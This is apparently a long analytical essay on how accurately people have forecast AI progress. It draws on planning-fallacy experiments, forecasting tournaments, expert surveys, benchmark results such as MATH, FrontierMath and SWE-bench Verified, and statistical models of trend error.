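They also suggest testing a trend whose causes are unclear by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law does well, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it while industrial civilisation continued. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which covers biological evolution as well as technology, does badly, because one more meteor impact could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years. The test relies on the forecaster's imagination, but to apply it the forecaster has to say what keeps the trend going.

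### Plans and the steps left out

Small risks compound across the steps of a plan, just as they do in an AI agent's task. If a project has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to go as planned, the chance that all of them do is 35%. If the project also needs five similar steps that nobody listed, the chance falls to 21%. People usually find each step reassuring on its own and don't multiply the probabilities together.

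This calculation is weaker evidence against a plan than it looks. If one common cause, such as the team's skill, decides how every step goes, the chance that the whole plan works may be closer to 90% than to 35%. Even if something will probably go wrong, the delay may be small, depending on how badly it goes. Suppose each step should take a month and a step that goes wrong takes two. The ten steps then take 11 months on average, which few people would call a failed forecast. If a step that goes wrong takes ten months, the average rises to 19.

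In four of the five experiments in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, even familiar ones that involved no new technology. In the first experiment, 37 psychology students predicted when they would submit their final-year theses. Those who finished took 55.5 days on average instead of the predicted 33.9, and only 30% of the whole group met their own best estimate. Fewer than half had finished by the date they gave for everything going as badly as it possibly could.

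In the second experiment, 104 students each chose one academic task and one other task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. They expected the academic tasks to take 5.8 days on average, but those they finished took 10.7. They were 74% confident of meeting their predictions for these tasks and met 37% of them. The researchers had told some students that they would check the predictions for accuracy, but these students were just as optimistic as the rest.

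The third experiment suggests why. In it, 78 students spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder as they predicted when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of the thoughts were about plans for doing the work, 3% about what might go wrong and 1% about past problems. When the researchers asked, most of the students could remember being late before. But they attributed their own lateness to causes that were more temporary and more specific to the occasion than the causes they gave for a friend's. An AI researcher who attributes the failures of the 1960s to the methods of that decade may well be right, but is giving the same kind of explanation as an over-optimistic student would.

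*Backward planning*, a later paper on the order in which people plan their steps, cites studies that also found underestimation in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks. Large construction projects provide extreme cases. Planners in 1957 expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

### Forecasting from similar cases

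The usual remedy is to forecast from a reference class, starting from how similar projects turned out rather than from the plan. The thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. If a student on next year's course predicts 30 days, a forecaster can multiply by that ratio and predict about 49 without knowing anything about the thesis.

An online essay, *Planning Fallacy*, recommends this or, better still, asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects took. It warns that the answer will sound "hideously long" but says "This answer is true." Buehler and colleagues' last two experiments do not support that much confidence.

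In the fourth study, 123 students predicted when they would complete a one-hour computer exercise, due in one or two weeks. One group only made a prediction. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A third group also worked out what date that habit implied for this exercise and described how they might come to finish then.

| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average error in either direction |
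|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Connected past work to this exercise | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past made little difference to the students' predictions. Connecting it to the exercise removed the optimism, but the average size of the error stayed about the same because overestimates now balanced the underestimates. The students said they typically finished about a day before a deadline, but most would have been much too pessimistic if they had predicted that.

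In the fifth experiment, another 123 students acted as outsiders, each predicting when one of the students from the prediction-only group would finish. They predicted 8.5 days on average, but those students took 6.8, so the outsiders were too pessimistic and no more accurate. Armstrong and colleagues cite these experiments when they write that managers are often good at estimating projects in which they are not directly involved, but the outsiders' results give that claim little support. Forecasting from similar cases seems to correct a consistent bias, which helps people who make many forecasts or for whom being late is especially harmful, but it does much less to make a single predicted date accurate.

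Anyone who applies the method to AI also has to decide which cases are similar. The Dartmouth proposal asked for ten people for two months. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1*, an online version of Armstrong and colleagues' chapter on the workshop, called the proposal a project estimate and grouped it with other ambitious scientific and industrial projects. He suggested Japan's Fifth Generation project, which failed, and the Manhattan Project, which produced an atomic bomb. He excluded the Moon landing because he thought it mostly required scaling up known methods. A forecaster who compares AI to projects like the Fifth Generation will expect failure, while one who compares it to the Manhattan Project will expect success within a few years.

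Past forecasts of AI are another possible reference class. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like the others. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast of "about 20 years" given without further argument. But most of the forecasts had not yet come due, so we can't use them to estimate how late such predictions usually are. Muehlhauser adds that the collection is not very diverse. Of the 65 forecasts in the version he studied, 23 came from one person's interviews and 18 from a close-knit group of futurists.

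### Reasons to report success

Researchers who need money have a motive to promise results. Patrick Winston, a prominent researcher at MIT, admitted in the 1982 *Fortune* article that this had affected the field. When funding was hard to get, he said, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration." His admission is more credible than an opponent's accusation because he was describing his own side, but it is one man's recollection and he gave no figures.

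People also mark their own forecasts generously. In a 1999 book, Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them, counting anything that had come true by 2011 as correct. The volunteers rated the statements true or weakly true in 228 of 531 assessments, or 43%. In reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself, he scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues thought 43% was impressive for such specific predictions, but worried that someone who scores himself at around 90% will not learn much from his mistakes.

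Evidence from the current companies is mixed. GPT-6 Astra looked much better behaved in OpenAI's own test than in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, but the tests differed, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI chose a flattering one. OpenAI also shelved its next model after its own tests went badly, and said so publicly.

Self-interest can also discourage researchers from exaggerating. McDermott and other senior researchers warned their colleagues about inflated expectations in 1984, near the height of enthusiasm for expert systems, because they feared a collapse in funding. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. The students who knew that researchers would check their predictions were as optimistic as the others. Researchers probably do exaggerate at times, but forecasts would tend to predict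 progress too early even if they never did.

### The sceptics of 1961

Some people seem to have foreseen the difficulties, which is a problem for the claim that nobody could have. John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, gave a lecture in 1961 on the limits of the programs of the day, and began by saying that he was no expert on computers. John McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it assumed that computers would stay as they were. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". When Marvin Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait. Pierce later led the committee whose report ended most American funding for machine translation.

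Shannon, who took part in the same discussion, said that attempts to simulate thought had had only limited success, and that pattern recognition, judgment and insight were unusually difficult for computers. He suspected that these abilities might require a different type of machine, in which large groups of components perform a function together and no single component has a simple, describable job. A neural network fits that description fairly well. Shannon had been one of the four organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, so he may have become more cautious as the work went on.

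Muehlhauser asked himself what he would have believed at the time. If he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have accepted their forecasts. If he had spent more than 40 hours and seriously tried to estimate the pace of progress, he thinks he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce. If he is right, a research funder could have avoided the mistake by having one analyst study the question for about a working week.

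Muehlhauser admits, however, that he can never read Dreyfus's 1965 report without knowing how AI research turned out. The choice of sceptics raises the same problem. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published a book against AI in 1961, and he too was right that success was not close. One of his main arguments was that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out intelligent machines. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but Taube doesn't seem to have answered the obvious reply that brains are intelligent despite it. He also appeared to argue that machines cannot learn, while admitting that some programs had learned to play checkers. An analyst who consulted Taube would have reached a correct conclusion for bad reasons, and could not have told when it stopped being correct.

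Shannon's forecasting record is also weaker than Muehlhauser suggests. Mitchell quotes him as saying in 1961, "I confidently expect" that within 10 or 15 years something not far from the robot of science fiction would emerge from the laboratory. This is hard to reconcile with his cautious remarks at the panel. The most natural reading is that he saw what was wrong with existing computers and expected someone to fix it soon. If so, he identified the obstacle correctly but underestimated by decades how long it would take to overcome.

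Armstrong and colleagues are much less confident than Muehlhauser that anyone could have picked the right side. They argue that the Dartmouth proposal should have been more reliable than Dreyfus by every ordinary sign of quality. Its organisers were leading experts who had divided the problem into parts and knew about many of the pitfalls, whereas Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing. Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions very wrong, which is a little harsh, since it promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of its problems. But the enormous difficulty of those problems was not obvious in 1955.

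Dreyfus also went too far. He concluded from the failings of the programs of 1965 that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people should think about non-digital automata. Someone who accepted his whole argument would have been right for a few decades, but badly wrong once researchers succeeded with other programs on digital computers.

These two assessments are about different dates, which accounts for much of the disagreement. In 1955 there was almost no record of programs to study. Ten years later researchers had reached the obstacles, so an analyst could see that several lines of work had slowed in similar ways. Muehlhauser is most confident about an investigation after 1965.

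### What a forecaster can foresee

A forecaster can be fairly sure that an ambitious project will run into some trouble. Even in ordinary life, students in Buehler and colleagues' classroom survey said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected. But predicting trouble is of little use by itself, because researchers get around some obstacles without losing any time.

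Analysts can sometimes foresee what kind of difficulty will arise. Shannon, Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus found real obstacles by comparing what people do when they translate or play chess with what the programs did. An analyst can make the same comparison today by listing what a demonstration left out. This works best for obstacles that current methods already face, and badly for those that will appear only when systems are much better or much more widely used.

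Estimating the usual delay requires a record of similar projects, including those that finished on time. The thesis students took 1.6 times as long as they expected, the builders of the Sydney Opera House took nearly three times as long, and a computer took four times as long to become chess champion as Simon had forecast. Only the thesis figure covers a complete group. The other two cases are famous because they were late, so averaging the three figures would exaggerate the usual delay.

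Forecasting a date also requires estimating when any missing ideas will arrive. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that an Air Force study group did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He estimated that this left about five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers, and 15 years to use it. But he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", which puts the thinking machines anywhere between 1975 and 2465. He could have given a much narrower range for mostly routine work, but this problem still needed new ideas, so his range was a more honest forecast than the single date.

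## Expected obstacles that gave way

Simon and Dostert expected too much of AI too soon. Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake, expecting a task to stay out of reach for years when researchers were months from managing it. Comparing the two errors requires collecting forecasts before anyone knows the answers and then scoring all of them. Several groups have done this since 2016, and most of their forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks.

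### The scored forecasts

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts, to run a tournament on AI progress with cash prizes. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, Prieto calculated how much probability the forecasters had placed below the true value. If forecasters have no bias, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and across the 69 questions they roughly were.

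Behind the even spread, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that all the questions about computing power and papers have much to do with AI. Some used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers that appear within six months may depend more on conference dates than on growth in the field. The benchmark questions, on which forecasters were too cautious, are therefore the better evidence.

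The best-known errors of this kind involved two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of competition problems for strong high-school students, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from exams in many subjects. When researchers introduced MATH in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of it. They reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just larger models.

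That summer Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which skilled forecasters predicted the best AI benchmark scores for June 2022. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, they expected about 13% on MATH and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, and the result was 68%. Steinhardt had expected less progress on MATH than the forecasters did.

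The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, a large language model with extra training on mathematical text. It wrote out its working step by step, tried each problem many times and gave the most common answer. The benchmark's creators were partly right, since size alone had not been enough, but the other improvements took about a year and a half to arrive. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the miss much smaller. On the contest's other two benchmarks, models did slightly better than expected at recognising actions in videos (75% instead of 73%) and worse at recognising images altered to fool them (67% instead of 70%).

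A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters (people with exceptional records on earlier questions) and subject specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known answers. Specialists had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models later reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test), while superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

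These forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions favoured such a rule because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

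### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school history essay. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the answers and found no overall bias, with six milestones met earlier than the median expert had predicted and six later. But Planned Obsolescence notes that language and programming advanced faster than the experts had expected, while game playing and robotics advanced more slowly.

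Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly new experts. A year later, Alexander counted nine milestones that had come early and none that had come late or on time. The experts' earliest median forecast was 2024, so no milestone could yet be late in 2023, and the count was almost bound to be one-sided.

The individual answers are better evidence of a mistake. Machines had already reached three of the nine milestones when the experts predicted them. For instance, a program beat top poker players in 2019, but the experts expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more three months after the survey, four to ten years before the experts' dates. The date for the typical milestone had also moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. Alexander suspects that many experts choose a delay that sounds reasonable, such as six years for something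 hard but not impossible, and would choose the same delay whenever someone asked.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest, a newsletter, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the results. The forecasters were unusually optimistic, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

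The survey participants' best forecast was less impressive than it looks. They predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would rise from 2% to 40%, and it reached 40.7%. But while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the top score to 24%. Figures in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* indicate that about two thirds of the ranked participants submitted their forecasts after that announcement.

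The largest miss was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, where forecasters expected a score of 62% and the result was 82%. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen of them gave. Some had relied on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in such a sensitive field.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports forecasts that AI scientists, economists and other specialists made in late 2025 about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

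The conclusion is probably right, but this result is weak evidence for it. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier leading models had solved one each and three between them. The 95% confidence interval for five successes in 15 is about 12% to 62%, which includes the experts' 14%. By the spring of 2026, the panel had in any case raised its expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

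| Forecasts | Expected | Result | Progress expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament, benchmarks | Ranges | Mostly higher | Too little |
| Metaculus tournament, computing power and papers | Ranges | Mostly lower | Too much |
| 2021 contest, MATH | 13% | 50% | Too little |
| 2021 contest, MMLU | 57% | 68% | Too little |
| 2022 tournament, four AI results | Average probability 10% (superforecasters), 25% (specialists) | All four happened | Too little |
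| 2016 expert survey | Median dates | Six early, six late | Balanced |
| 2022 expert survey | Median dates | Nine early, none due | Too little |
| 2025 survey, RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| 2025 survey, FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| 2025 survey, OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | Too little |
| 2025 survey, Cybench | 62% | 82% | Too little |
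| 2025 survey, SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too much |
| Late 2025 panel, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too little |

The rows in the table are not all independent errors. The MATH and MMLU scores, the Olympiad medal and ChatGPT's five milestones all resulted from language models improving rapidly, so anyone who underestimated these models in 2021 was likely to get all of them wrong. Forecasters have also learned from the surprise. In mid-2022 Steinhardt made new forecasts for the following July, and both results fell near the middle of his ranges.

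### Two hard tests that fell quickly

Test designers have repeatedly tried to write problems that would stay difficult for AI. Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, opened in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The model then solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved.

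The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 the test's maintainers issued a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath as a whole. If the same share of the original Tier 4 was faulty and every faulty problem was impossible to solve, the 2025 models had only 29 solvable problems and would have scored about 9% on them. The corrections therefore explain very little of the rise.

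ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into small game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

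That last figure is comparable with the others because it comes from the standard software the foundation uses for every company's model. The same model scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. Much of what still looked like a limit of the model in September came from the software around it.

Neither test came with a scored forecast, so neither result belongs in the table. But they do show that a low score is weak evidence of how long models will take to solve a test, because designers choose problems that current models fail. If a designer writes 200 problems, the best model solves half of them, and the designer keeps only the other half, the finished test starts at 0%. A slightly better model may then solve many of the remaining problems, so models that score near zero could be months or years from success.

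### The slowdown in pretraining

A forecaster in November 2024 had good reason to expect a serious obstacle. Companies built language models by pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word across a large amount of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that the prediction error fell smoothly as they used more data, larger networks and more computation. In their fit, the error was proportional to computation raised to the power of −0.05, so ten times as much computation reduced the error by about 11%.

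This formula already implies diminishing returns, since each further 11% reduction takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. It also doesn't measure usefulness. The companies were betting that each reduction would bring new abilities, as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-4. In May 2024 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, compared the computers behind GPT-3, GPT-4 and the next model to a shark, an orca and a whale. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had offered to bet that hallucinations would not end soon, wrote in Fortune (2025) that the whale still hadn't come.

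By then, Futurism's *Road Block* had relayed a story from The Information, a technology news site, that gains from scale were slowing in OpenAI's next flagship model. According to a press report quoted by Econlib, this model, known internally as Orion, had missed the company's targets and did poorly on programming questions it had not been trained on, and three leading companies were getting diminishing returns. These accounts came from inside companies that did not publish the results, but they fit OpenAI's later decision to release Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and keep the name GPT-5 for a later model.

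OpenAI had already found another way to improve its models. In September 2024, two months before those reports, it had released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason before answering. Companies have not published every detail of the method, but the basics are known. The model attempts a problem with a checkable answer many times, writing out its reasoning each time. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model also reasons at length when someone uses it, so the company can get better answers by using more computation per question, without a larger network.

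OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical Olympiad, while o1 solved 74%. o1's successor, o3, announced in December, made the jump from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 72%.

The fourth condition for an unanticipated technical difficulty is that the obstacle must account for a delay. Anyone who had forecast what larger pretraining runs would achieve by themselves was too optimistic. But there was no delay in the progress forecast by extending the trend in mathematics or programming scores, because a replacement method was ready before most outsiders had heard of the problem. Bar-Hillel's colleagues in machine translation waited about thirty years for a replacement method.

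The new method restored progress unevenly. It works best where a program can check the answer, and Marcus objected that the gains were in areas such as coding and mathematics, whereas GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 in all areas. In METR's November 2026 results, models progressed steadily on checkable tasks but did weaker work where they needed judgment, which suggests that his objection still has some merit.

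### Marcus's wall

Marcus had predicted such a slowdown well before it happened. In March 2022, he argued in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that the scaling laws were only observations, which might stop holding, and that they measured word prediction instead of comprehension. He cited research in which larger models became more fluent but not more truthful or better at reasoning. He wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He recommended hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbols and explicit rules. As evidence, he pointed to a recent contest in the dungeon game NetHack in which a purely symbolic program had beaten the best neural network by three to one.

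The title of Gary Marcus's 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was bolder than its carefully hedged text. Sam Altman, Yann LeCun and Elon Musk all mocked the title, and new results soon made it look wrong. Marcus had written that deep learning by itself struggled even with arithmetic, but less than four months later Minerva solved half the problems in the MATH benchmark. GPT-4, released a year after the essay, scored 86% on MMLU, compared with 44% for GPT-3.

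In *CONFIRMED*, published in November 2024, Marcus treated the Orion report as proof that he had been right. A few months later, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he set out his case in more detail. He conceded that he had published too soon, that there had been one more huge advance, and that he had not foreseen how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports from web sources, would work. But he argued that scaling had slowed, that progress had required a new technique, and that models still invented facts. He told Communications of the ACM that he had always meant that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence.

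The record supports Marcus on the need for new techniques, but his claim that they were the hybrids he had recommended is more doubtful. He counts DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as partly hybrid because rules check some of its answers during training. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026) makes a similar argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs its language model inside ordinary software with hundreds of if-then branches. This definition is so broad that almost any language model connected to a conventional program is a hybrid, and it would be hard to build a useful product that proved him wrong. But the definition predates these systems. The 2022 essay already counted DeepMind's Go program as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with a search through possible moves.

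The essay was a poor guide to timing. The slowdown became public two years and eight months after Marcus suggested it might have begun, and by then o1 was already available. Like Dreyfus, he described a real limit of the method then in use, but readers who took it as a limit on progress would have expected far too little.

### A faulty test: SWE-bench Verified

The 2025 forecasters overestimated progress on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It has 500 problems from real Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault or missing feature, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, partly because scores had been rising fast and many companies were working to improve them. The best result was 80.9%, only six points higher than half a year earlier.

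Epoch AI found this puzzling. It doubted that faulty problems were to blame, since earlier analyses had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. The many models it had tested had also together solved 87% of the problems. The shortfall could have meant that models were struggling with the hardest part of programming.

About a month later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) offered another explanation. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole test. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One required a function called get_annotation, a name that is not in the problem description. In another 26, the tests checked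 for things that were not in the description, such as fixes for three bugs when it mentioned only one. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But models passed some of them because their training data included the answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. For one of these, the model recalled a parameter from a project's release notes that the tests required but the problem description did not make clear. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's description and the original programmers' fix when given only the problem's identifying number.

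These two faults distort the score in opposite directions. If the best model passed 31 of the 82 faulty problems, as GPT-5.2 apparently did, then its total of 80.9% means it solved about 373 of the other 418, or 89%, which is almost exactly what the forecasters expected for the whole test. That figure is probably too high, since the model may also have remembered answers to some of the sound problems. Still, much of the apparent obstacle was in the tests, and a forecaster who took the flat scores as a limit of the models would have been mistaken. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and has asked other companies to do the same.

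### Do forecasts of practical use err the other way?

Forecasts of practical use have often been too early in the same years that benchmark forecasts were too cautious. Driverless cars are the obvious example. The experts of 2016 also expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. That same year Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, told people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. By 2022, according to Nautilus, it had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton's deadline was for the quality of the readings. Replacement is a stricter test because it also depends on hospitals and the rest of a radiologist's job, but his advice about training assumed that better readings would lead to replacement.

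Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, has said that models become impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI quotes this remark and thinks its review largely supports it, with the large exception of revenue. The 2025 forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But revenue grew almost fivefold from the correct figure, while most of those who explained their method in terms of growth rates expected it to double or triple. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

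Revenue is evidence that customers find a product worth buying, which can happen long before the product can do a whole job unsupervised. A programmer may pay for a tool that is right four times in five, but a driverless taxi with that record would be too unsafe to carry passengers. Most of the forecasts that came too early required a machine to replace a person or work dependably in the physical world. Even forecasters who were optimistic about AI expected too little of it in work where people can check the output and discard the mistakes.

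The evidence for this division is much weaker than the evidence about benchmarks. The forecasts of replacement are mostly famous individual cases, and the revenue result covers a single year. Forecasters also have fewer measurements to extrapolate from for practical effects than for benchmarks, and Epoch AI suggests this is partly why the 2025 forecasters predicted practical effects less accurately.

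## How much error a trend forecast should allow for

Simple rules that extend the current trend have a respectable record, and in the 2022 tournament individual forecasters failed to beat one. A good explanation from people who defend such rules is that researchers were already running into obstacles while the trend was forming, so its rate already includes the resulting delays. Suppose a company doubles its systems' performance every 12 months, but would have needed only nine without failed training runs and dead ends. A forecaster who extends this trend assumes that similar obstacles will keep adding three months to each doubling. Anyone who then moves the date back because something always goes wrong is counting those obstacles twice.

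This is a good argument about ordinary obstacles. It covers all obstacles only if they are many and small, they occur independently, and the effort that overcame past ones keeps growing.

### Many small obstacles or one large one

A team that meets 100 minor obstacles a year, each with a 50% chance of delaying it by two days, would lose 100 days a year on average. The standard deviation would be only 10 days, so a few years of its record would be a good guide to the next few. A second team faces a single obstacle that has a 10% chance of turning up in any year and delays the team by 1,000 days when it does. This team would also lose 100 days a year on average, but there is a 48% chance that a seven-year record would contain no such obstacle, in which case a forecast that extends the record would allow for none of the loss.

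Some obstacles in AI have been overcome gradually, and others only after a single change of method. Chess programmers made small, steady gains for decades, while translation researchers waited about thirty years for the change they needed.

Independent delays partly cancel out. If the first team's 100 obstacles instead all depend on one chip shortage, so that either all or none occur, the average loss is still 100 days but the standard deviation rises from 10 days to 100. The leading AI companies use similar methods and buy many of their chips from the same supplier, so their delays are probably not independent.

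### Effort that keeps growing

Moore's law, the usual example of a trend that survived every obstacle, needed more and more researchers to continue. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 6.6% a year over 45 years. The growing number of researchers made up for the decline in what each one achieved. If the industry had stopped hiring in 1985, the same obstacles would probably have slowed the trend.

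A trend in cost over time can hide a dependence on production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared two ways of forecasting the cost of 51 products. One extends the fall in cost per year, and the other extends the fall in cost per doubling of total production. They did about equally well because production of most products had grown at a steady exponential rate. As long as that continues, the two methods give the same forecast. When production growth changes, the forecasts diverge, and the time trend is a poor guide if production drove the costs down.

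The effort behind AI progress is largely computing power. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, three more years of growth would require 125 times as much computation.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what would happen if growth in computing power slowed. In their model, the length of task an AI system can complete depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power. Because computing power and task length both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so if computing power grows half as fast, task length does too. With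 OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model gives 2033 instead of 2029 as the year when a system can complete month-long tasks half the time.

Their evidence for the proportionality, which they don't consider decisive, comes from two families of language models. Task length rose with training computation roughly as the model predicts, but levelled off somewhat at the top of the range. The model also assumes that computing power, rather than labour, limits research, so it would fail if AI systems began to do much of the research themselves. Still, the model shows that a forecaster can check the premise about effort in advance, because companies publish or leak their spending plans.

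### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how wrong trend forecasts usually are. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and milk, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. They then tested forecasts for each one by hindcasting, which means they pretended to be at some point in the past, forecast the following years from the preceding six years of data, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Forecasting up to 20 years ahead gave them 6,391 errors to study.

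Their model works with the logarithm of cost, but the same mathematics applies to the logarithm of performance. In natural logarithms, every doubling adds 0.69, so exponential growth becomes a straight line. The model is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K, the yearly scatter. This model is a random walk with drift. The common method of fitting a straight line to the data instead assumes that a bad year is a temporary departure and that progress will return to the line. In a random walk, the shortfall persists because the next year starts from where the bad year ended.

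A forecaster who estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and looks T years ahead can go wrong in two ways. T new shocks will occur, each with variance K², which adds K²T. The estimated drift is also an average of m noisy changes, so it has a variance of K²/m. An error in the yearly rate repeats itself every year, so after T years it is T times as large and its variance is T² times as large, which adds K²T²/m. The total variance of the error is

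K²(T + T²/m)

With seven past changes and a forecast three years ahead, the bracket is 3 + 9/7, or about 4.29, and the standard error is its square root times K, or about 2.1K. A longer record would reduce this error only modestly, because the three new shocks would leave an error of 1.7K even with unlimited past data. For forecasts further ahead than the record is long, uncertainty about the drift adds more error than the shocks do.

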